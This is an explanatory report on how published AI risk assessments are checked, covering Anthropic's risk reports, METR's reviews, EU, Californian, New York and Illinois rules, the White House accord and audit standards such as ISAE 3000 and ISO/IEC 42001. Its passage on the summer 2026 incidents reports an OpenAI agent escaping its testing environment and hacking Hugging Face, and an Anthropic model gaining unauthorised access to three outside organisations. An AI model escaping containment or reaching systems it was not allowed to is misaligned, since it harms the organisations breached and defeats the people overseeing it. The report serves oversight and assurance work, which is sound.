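# What makes buyers and regulators trust a published AI risk assessment

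## What an AI risk assessment is and how disclosure differs from assurance

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and how far safeguards reduce it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, assess their own products and publish many of these assessments online. Readers such as a hospital group choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium, or an official deciding whether to intervene then have to act on them, but can rarely repeat the developer's tests or inspect its records. Disclosure, in which a developer makes a claim or its evidence public, therefore differs from assurance, in which a competent party other than the developer examines the evidence against stated criteria and reaches its own conclusion.

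### What an assessment claims

A full assessment names a hazard (the way harm could come about), its severity and likelihood, the safeguards against it, and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. The February edition of *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, covers four hazards this way. One is that individuals or small groups with few resources might use a model to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, vetting of users the company exempts from screening, and controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company judges the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

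Readers need to know which risk a rating of "very low" describes. Anthropic separates the risk its systems add on top of everyone else's from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A developer can truthfully report that it adds little risk even when the industry's total risk is large.

A verbal rating also leaves the reader to guess the number behind it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a numerical alternative, in which risk becomes unacceptable once the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. A system can clearly exceed that threshold, but it is hard to see what test would establish a probability so small. Verbal ratings are easier to defend, but they can hide changes in risk. In its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk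 very low but higher than for previous models, and a reader who saw only the label would have missed the increase.

### The documents that carry the claim

Developers publish a system card, also called a model card, when they release a model. It reports the tests they ran, the limits they found and the safeguards they applied. A risk report comes out periodically and covers the company as well as its latest product. Anthropic's risk report includes models that only its staff use, and assesses capabilities and safeguards together to reach an overall judgement of risk. Its system cards do not include that overall judgement.

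A safety framework, which comes before the risk assessment, is a developer's policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least twelve companies had one by late 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists what each of the company's risk reports must contain. Frameworks change, so what a developer means when it says it complied with its framework depends on the date. The July 2026 text of Anthropic's policy is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. An earlier version committed the company to bringing its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now keeps its most ambitious measures as recommendations to the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to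 follow alone.

The most demanding of these documents is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts, and engineers in that tradition maintain the document from the start of development until the system's retirement. Buhl and colleagues break it into four components:

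- objectives, such as keeping risk below a given level;
- arguments that the system meets them;
- evidence that the arguments are true;
- the scope within which all this holds, including who can use the system and with what safeguards in place.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and requires the developer to argue otherwise. The developer must show that staff followed the safety framework and explain why following it keeps risk acceptable. If the framework treats models below some capability threshold as safe, the developer also has to justify that threshold.

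In practice, the categories overlap. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument on misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, followed by a list of limitations. This structure is close to that of a safety case. It lets an outsider reject one claim, for example that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and see what else in the argument fails without it.

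### Who reads it, and for what

A company or agency choosing a supplier is deciding whether a product suits one use. A hospital buying software to summarise patient notes, for example, would welcome a finding that the underlying model will not help anyone build a pathogen, but it also needs to know how often the summaries are wrong, where patient data goes, and whether the product uses the same model version and safeguards that were tested. Anthropic says its risk reports concentrate on catastrophes and leave other harms to other documents, so a buyer can read one of these reports in full and still lack most of the information needed to make a purchase.

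Insurers need standardised, quantifiable data to price a policy, so a rating such as "low" is of little use to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that some insurers have excluded AI-related harms altogether because the risks are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised.

A regulator deciding whether to intervene has to look at the company as much as the product. It will want to know whether the developer did what it said it would, what the developer runs internally but has not released, who approved the decision, and what the developer knew at the time. Much of that is confidential. A summary that is adequate for the hospital would be useless for an investigation, and the full file would contain far more than the hospital could use and might help an attacker.

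### One claim, followed through

The shortest rating in Anthropic's February 2026 report is "very low", for the risk from automated research and development. In this scenario, models do technical research themselves, so fast that they upset the balance of power between nations or, if the models have dangerous goals of their own, cause catastrophe directly.

As evidence, Anthropic cited evaluations in which Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, carried out long software engineering tasks to a high standard. Anthropic judged that the model was still far from able to automate all the work that research requires. The company also cited a survey about use of the model.

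METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then reviewed this part of the report with access to some non-public material. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative in its summary. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

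The last step is to follow up when the facts change, which here happened within months. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that Anthropic had also raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

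A self-published risk assessment contains the developer's claim and the evidence it chose to cite, but it cannot provide an outside check, however candid it is. It can provide follow-up only in part. Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. That is a real commitment, but Anthropic itself makes the determination that starts the 30-day period.

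### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit may include evaluations but goes further, into a company's practices, records and claims. Brundage and colleagues define auditing of frontier developers as rigorous outside verification of their safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. (They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence a given audit can support.)

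The terms "audit" and "assurance" have no settled meanings. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly done after deployment and somewhat punitive. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers how the system is built and aims to improve it along the way, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues call an audit. A buyer told that a model "has passed an audit" therefore learns little without knowing whether the auditors questioned staff and read internal records or only tested the product.

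Certification is a body's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation is a check on that body, which gives people a reason to trust its certificates. For auditors of frontier AI, accreditation is still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme and for an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke a firm's standing.

Accountants have defined the roles in assurance in more detail than anyone else. Their international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, ISAE 3000, requires three parties, which ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, lists as the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. For an AI risk assessment, the developer is responsible for the systems and usually makes the claim, the practitioner checks it, and the buyer, insurer or regulator relies on the result. The New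 Zealand edition, the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000 (Revised)* (2026), defines the purpose of assurance as raising the confidence of users other than the responsible party. A review that a developer commissions for its own information does not meet that definition, however good it is. The standard calls whoever hires the practitioner the engaging party. This may well be the developer, which is one reason for concern about the practitioner's independence.

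Under the standard, an omission can also be a misstatement, so a developer that accurately reports nine good test results but leaves out a bad tenth may have misstated its position. The standard also normally lets a practitioner accept the work only if there are suitable criteria for measuring the claim and the intended users can see those criteria. A risk rating of "very low" with no defined scale would be hard to assure, because the practitioner would have nothing to check it against. "We ran every test our framework requires and reported all the results" is far easier to assure, but it is a smaller claim than the one most readers care about.

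### Two strengths of opinion

The standard allows two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then states a positive opinion. Applied to an AI developer, it might read:

> In our opinion, the company's statement that it completed all the safety tests in its framework before release is correct in all material respects.

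For limited assurance the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and words the result as a negative:

> On the basis of our limited procedures, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the company's statement is materially wrong.

A limited assurance conclusion is easy to mistake for a reasonable assurance one. It reports what a search found, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. The assurance standard still requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and it covers only the statement in question. A company could complete every test in its framework and still have a dangerous model if the framework contained the wrong tests.

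METR's reviews take neither form. They are experts' arguments that set out agreements and objections point by point. The work behind them varies a good deal, so readers can't tell how thorough a review was just from knowing that an outside group did it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive other non-public data.

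### Being believed and deserving belief

A published risk assessment is credible if readers believe it and accurate if the risk really is as low as the developer says. Whether it deserves belief is a separate question, which depends on how well its evidence and reasoning support its conclusion.

A long document with numbered claims looks rigorous even when the claims are wrong, so readers can trust a report more than they should. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge critics who say the format gives false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and review. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, although there is little empirical evidence that they are.

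A developer may also be unable to publish the best evidence for a true claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given the record of this in other industries. But sceptics who cannot see the evidence have to discount even a careful developer's claims.

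METR judged that the conclusion on automated research was probably accurate but that the evidence did not establish it. It reached a similar view of a companion report on sabotage, the danger that a model tampers with the work of the organisation using it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting subclaims weak. It said it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is respectable evidence, but no one had it when Anthropic decided to release the model.

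## What laws and public purchasing rules require

Developers began publishing most of these documents voluntarily. The European Union and California now require versions of them, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The laws require developers to document mostly the same information, but they differ in who can read it, whether anyone outside the company must check it, and the penalties for false statements.

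### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Providers must assess and reduce these risks.

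The Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025 sets out how providers can show that they meet the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider can show compliance in other ways. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the July 2025 version in full.

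Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. Among much else, it has to contain:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin the developer allowed and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold;
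- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, and how staff ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The random samples give modest protection against selective quotation, because a developer that picks its own transcripts can make a weak test look thorough. Five samples will not reveal much, but the AI Office can ask for more.

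The requirement that the developer state in advance what would overturn its argument is probably the more useful one, because the AI Office can hold the company to it. If one of those conditions occurs, or a serious incident or near miss undermines the argument, the developer must update the report. It must also send a new version at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as for a model that has not changed. Unlike Anthropic's 30-day promise, the six-month deadline does not depend on the developer noticing anything.

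The Code partly solves the problem of ratings such as "very low" that have no scale behind them. Developers must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. An assessor could check a claim that a model is below such a tier. But the estimate of the risk itself can still be a single word, and the Code gives "moderate" as an acceptable example.

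### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories to the Code must bring in independent external evaluators as well as run their own tests, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than another that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. That developer can proceed, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office.

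The second exception is understandable, since there are few qualified evaluators. But it also means that the Code allows an assessment to go without an outside check when evaluators are scarcest.

Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code leaves open whether a fee counts as financial dependence. A firm with fifty clients could reasonably argue that one fee does not make it dependent, unlike a small nonprofit that lives off a single contract. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk they are testing, and the developer must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

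A separate rule covers models already on sale. Developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions on security and user data. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluations may be more useful to a buyer than the confidential tests before release, because they can produce findings the buyer can read.

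The public has less right to see the Model Report. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Companies that build a model into their own products get a different document, which describes the model's capabilities and limits. They can also ask for more information, and normally get an answer within 14 days. The firm that sells note-summarising software to a hospital would qualify for this document, but the hospital, which only buys the finished product, would have to ask the firm for the information.

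### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act also lets it fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

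The AI Office first used these powers after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

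By 6 December the Commission had gone no further than those requests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing inside the companies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code seems to support that view, since its signatories agree to manage risk along a model's entire lifecycle and to assess dangers that include loss of control and cyberattacks. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law it was written to explain. If the lawyers are right, the EU's most detailed reporting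 rules would have little force over a model until it goes on sale.

### California's public report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those that also had revenues above $500 million the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition excludes harms below that scale, such as wrong summaries of patient notes.

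A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security of model weights, risks from internal use, and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not prescribe the approach. A company could apparently comply on third-party assessment by writing that it will use outside assessors when it thinks them helpful. The developer must follow its published framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Breaking the framework is a violation, which makes the commitments enforceable but also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

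When a large developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, but it can no longer leave the subject out, which helps readers who know to look for it.

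Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute does not require routine inspection of the unredacted version.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The law requires the office to guard them carefully but does not require it to check them.

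SB 53's ban on false statements is the part of the law closest to a guarantee for readers. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

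The rule is useful but narrow. It would cover a company that reports tests it never ran. It probably would not have covered the survey that METR criticised in Anthropic's February risk report, because describing weak evidence honestly is not lying. A rating such as "very low" is even harder to challenge, because a prosecutor would have to show what the true level of risk was, or that no reasonable company could have believed the rating. Proving either would require internal records that outsiders do not have. The law protects some of the people who might have them. Developers may not prevent staff responsible for critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, to the authorities, or punish them for doing so.

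California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be €15 million. For larger companies, the EU maximum rises with sales, while California's is fixed.

California and the EU also differ on incident reporting. California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might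 not fit any of these categories. The EU Code calls for a first report within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

### New York and the case for transparency

Later amendments brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) close to California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act and SB 53 as sharing one regulatory template. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also said that the attorney general could sue developers that fail to file reports or make false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither the amended act nor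 SB 53 requires annual outside audits.

There is a reasonable argument for requiring transparency instead of setting detailed rules for developers, but it does not show that a developer should be the only one to check whether it kept to its own rules. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might well have chosen tests that every leading model now passes. An auditor, however, can check a company against its own framework even if the company rewrites it every few months.

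### Illinois requires an audit

An analysis for the California Assembly describes committee amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit duty, so no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the act.

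Like its predecessors, the act also requires a public framework, transparency reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The act also has rules on auditors' access and on how developers report, keep and publish audit results, according to a bill summary from BillTrack50. Because buyers gain nothing from an audit they cannot read, those rules could matter as much as the audit itself.

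DLA Piper (2026) describes audits of AI models, while Levi and colleagues say the auditor checks the developer's compliance. A compliance audit would support a narrower conclusion, leaving open whether the framework contained the right tests. It would still close part of the gap that SB 53 leaves, because someone other than the developer would have looked at the records.

Illinois imposed an audit duty on frontier AI developers before anyone had settled who may audit them. California took up that question in September 2026 with two laws, described in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which would check AI developers much as accounting firms check accounts. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars anyone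 not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither law imposes an audit duty like Illinois's on frontier developers. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing for such auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

A buyer can learn from a registry that an auditor exists and has met some entry conditions. How much more the buyer can learn depends on standards that California's working groups have not yet written.

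### The White House accord

At federal level the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it calls for four layers of control:

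1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure problems get fixed.

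This structure is sensible and would be familiar to large banks. It lets the outside auditor report to the board without going through the managers whose work is under review. But in Mascellino's account, none of the four layers provides for sending the reports beyond the board to a regulator or to customers, so a buyer would know only that the company had promised to have itself checked.

The voluntary safety accord signed by Trump and AI chief executives creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI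 safety but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm to review controls that the firm had helped to design. Another might agree a scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks, and customers might then read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

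Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them. The objection still holds, because anyone can check it by comparing the accord with the EU Code, which does define independence and list qualifications. The accord also accepts either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so a company might meet the third layer's requirements with tests of the model alone.

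### What public buyers ask for

A government that buys AI can demand more than the law gives the public, because it can refuse to sign the contract. The US federal government has so far asked suppliers for rather little proof. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI. One set general rules for buying it, and the other required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them and to write an impact assessment, which leaves the checking to the buyer.

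A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, dealt with large language models. It told agencies to obtain at least four things from a supplier: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Its narrow purpose was to carry out a presidential order of July 2025, which said that language models bought by the government should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under that order, a supplier that loses its contract for breaking those principles may have to pay for removing the system.

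The system card therefore also serves as a contract document. A supplier has more reason to be careful with a card that a paying customer has asked for. However, the memorandum did not make an outside check a general condition of sale, so an agency that wants to know whether the card is accurate has to find out for itself.

European public bodies have a stronger template available. A community of public buyers that the European Commission supports issued updated model clauses for AI contracts in March 2025, with a full version for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for others. The full version has the supplier hand over technical documentation and instructions, show on request that it complies, and cooperate with an audit by the buyer or someone acting for it. The clauses are voluntary, and a town council buying a chatbot may have neither the bargaining power to insist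 on them nor the staff to carry out the audit. They do show that a contract can give a buyer what most of these laws do not, which is a right to look for itself. (Many buyers ask instead for an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report, a standard form of audit report on a supplier's controls.)

### One informed reader or many uninformed ones

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that, of the two largest regimes, California's makes reports public and the EU's sends disclosures directly to regulators. The EU's AI Office can read the whole argument, the test results and the random samples, but California's public reports are summaries with parts missing.

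The AI Office has the evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether its staff have studied a given report closely or merely filed it. The office's silence does not mean it has approved the report, so a buyer who assumes a model is safe because it is on sale in Europe is relying on a review that may not have happened. A public summary gets far more scrutiny, because researchers, journalists and competitors can compare it with earlier promises and with how the model behaves. But most of them can only check it for consistency, and a careless company could publish much the same summary as a careful one.

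A full report and a summary can support each other. A developer that files a full report with the EU's AI Office and a summary in California takes a risk if they disagree, because the AI Office can read both. This deters inconsistency only if someone at the AI Office compares them. If the published results of the Illinois audit turn out to be informative, the audit would be the first of these legal measures under which someone sees the confidential records and then tells the public what they found.

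| Regime | What the developer must produce | Who reads it | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Full Model Report, and a public summary where necessary | AI Office; the public sees only the summary | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries on internal use | Public; a state office for internal use | None required, but the report must state how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million per violation |
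| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Public and state authorities | No annual audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Close to California's, plus audit results | Public and state authorities | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Penalties, including for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Reports from internal teams and an outside assessor | Committee of the company's board | Auditor or evaluator, with independence undefined | None |
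| US federal purchasing of language models | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance, feedback channel | The agency that buys | None generally required | Loss of the contract and removal costs |

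## Audit standards and certificates

Most buyers have neither the AI Office's legal powers nor the staff to audit a supplier, so they ask for a certificate or report from an outside professional. The methods behind these documents come from long experience of checking accounts, factories and computer systems. Buyers easily overestimate what the documents cover.

### What a professional check consists of

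Accountants who check claims like those in an AI risk assessment follow ISAE 3000, the standard for limited and reasonable assurance. Laboratories, inspectors and certifiers follow the ISO/IEC 17000 family. The two use different terms, but under both, the auditor must first settle what to measure the claim against.

ISAE 3000 requires audit criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Our model refuses dangerous requests" is not reliable, because two auditors could test it and reach opposite conclusions. They would get about the same figure if the developer claimed instead that the model refuses at least 95% of a fixed list of 2,000 requests. That criterion is reliable, but it may still be incomplete if every request is in English, or not neutral if the developer dropped the requests its model handled badly.

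*Independent Evaluations*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, concludes that AI audits need criteria for the auditor as well as for the audit. One commenter wanted audits to stay close to yes-or-no questions because auditors might be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. That would make audits more consistent, but few important questions about a model have a yes-or-no answer. Where no agreed standard exists, an auditor may have to weigh several factors, and readers can follow the result only if the auditor discloses the audit's scope and method.

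The scope defines which company, product, version and period the audit covers. The auditor gathers evidence within that scope. A manager's assurance that staff ran a test is weak evidence. The test log is better, and running the test again is better still.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says assessors can confirm a developer's work on a frontier model by replicating tests, reviewing methods or carrying out a holistic review. Assessors who replicate tests usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They sometimes find that the developer made errors in running the original test, or that the model reacts strongly to small changes in wording.

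Methods reviewers check whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether a hacking exercise requires real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. They can miss mistakes staff made when running the test. In a holistic review, reviewers check the reasoning from the results to the decision, which is close to what METR did with Anthropic's reports. They can find bad inferences, but they may have to accept the test results without checking them.

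The ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary gives independence a technical meaning. The maker of a product is the first party, the buyer is the second, and a third party is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. A developer's system card is therefore a first-party statement, and a hospital that tests software before buying it performs a second-party check. The related rules for certifying management systems bar a certifier from also consulting on the client's system.

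Both traditions also provide for checks on the auditors' own work. An accounting firm must run a quality system, and for some engagements a senior reviewer from outside the team examines the work before the firm signs. At a certifier, nobody who carried out the audit can decide whether to issue the certificate. Desai wants AI assessors to face independent quality review too, and to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start.

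An accountant writes a report, which can give a clean opinion, a qualified one ("except for the following"), an adverse one, or no opinion if the evidence is missing. A limited assurance report must also summarise the work done, so that readers can judge how thorough it was. A certifier, by contrast, issues a certificate or withholds it. The audit report behind the certificate normally goes only to the certified company, so a buyer who wants to know what the auditors found has to ask that company for the report.

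### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. The organisation has to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, consider how its AI systems could affect people and society, and keep improving the management system. It must also compare its measures with the standard's list of controls and explain any it has left out.

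Certification usually runs in three-year cycles. Auditors first read the documents, then visit or interview staff to see whether practice matches the documents, and return at least once a year for a smaller check. Like most auditors, they work from samples.

A certificate therefore shows that a competent outsider found a working process for managing AI risk, but it contains no finding about how risky any model is. The organisation chooses its own risk criteria, and the certifier checks that it applied them. In principle, a company could pass after finding that its product makes serious mistakes every week, provided it accepted that risk through the proper channels and recorded the decision, while a company with an excellent product could fail because of poor records. To avoid confusion, the rules require certifiers to stop clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

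The process is still worth checking. A supplier that has never assigned responsibility for errors is unlikely to fix them quickly, and a test of its model would not show whether anyone was responsible. Kim and colleagues' prototype method for third-party assurance sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, lists questions for assessors to ask each of those people, and grades both the maturity of the process and the quality of the outcomes.

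ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, such as what auditors must know and how much time they must allow. An accreditation body checks the certifier against such rules. According to Sensiba, an American firm that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, the accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for that standard in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. A buyer looking at an early certificate might ask which rules the certifier was working under.

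### SOC 2 reports

American software suppliers more often offer a SOC 2 report. Umesh (2026) writes in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that independent licensed accountants, following the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), examine controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the supplier chooses which of the others to include. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

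A SOC 2 report is more useful than a one-page certificate because it contains the supplier's description of its system, the auditor's tests and any failures the auditor found. A careful buyer can learn a lot from these failures, for example that former employees kept their passwords for weeks.

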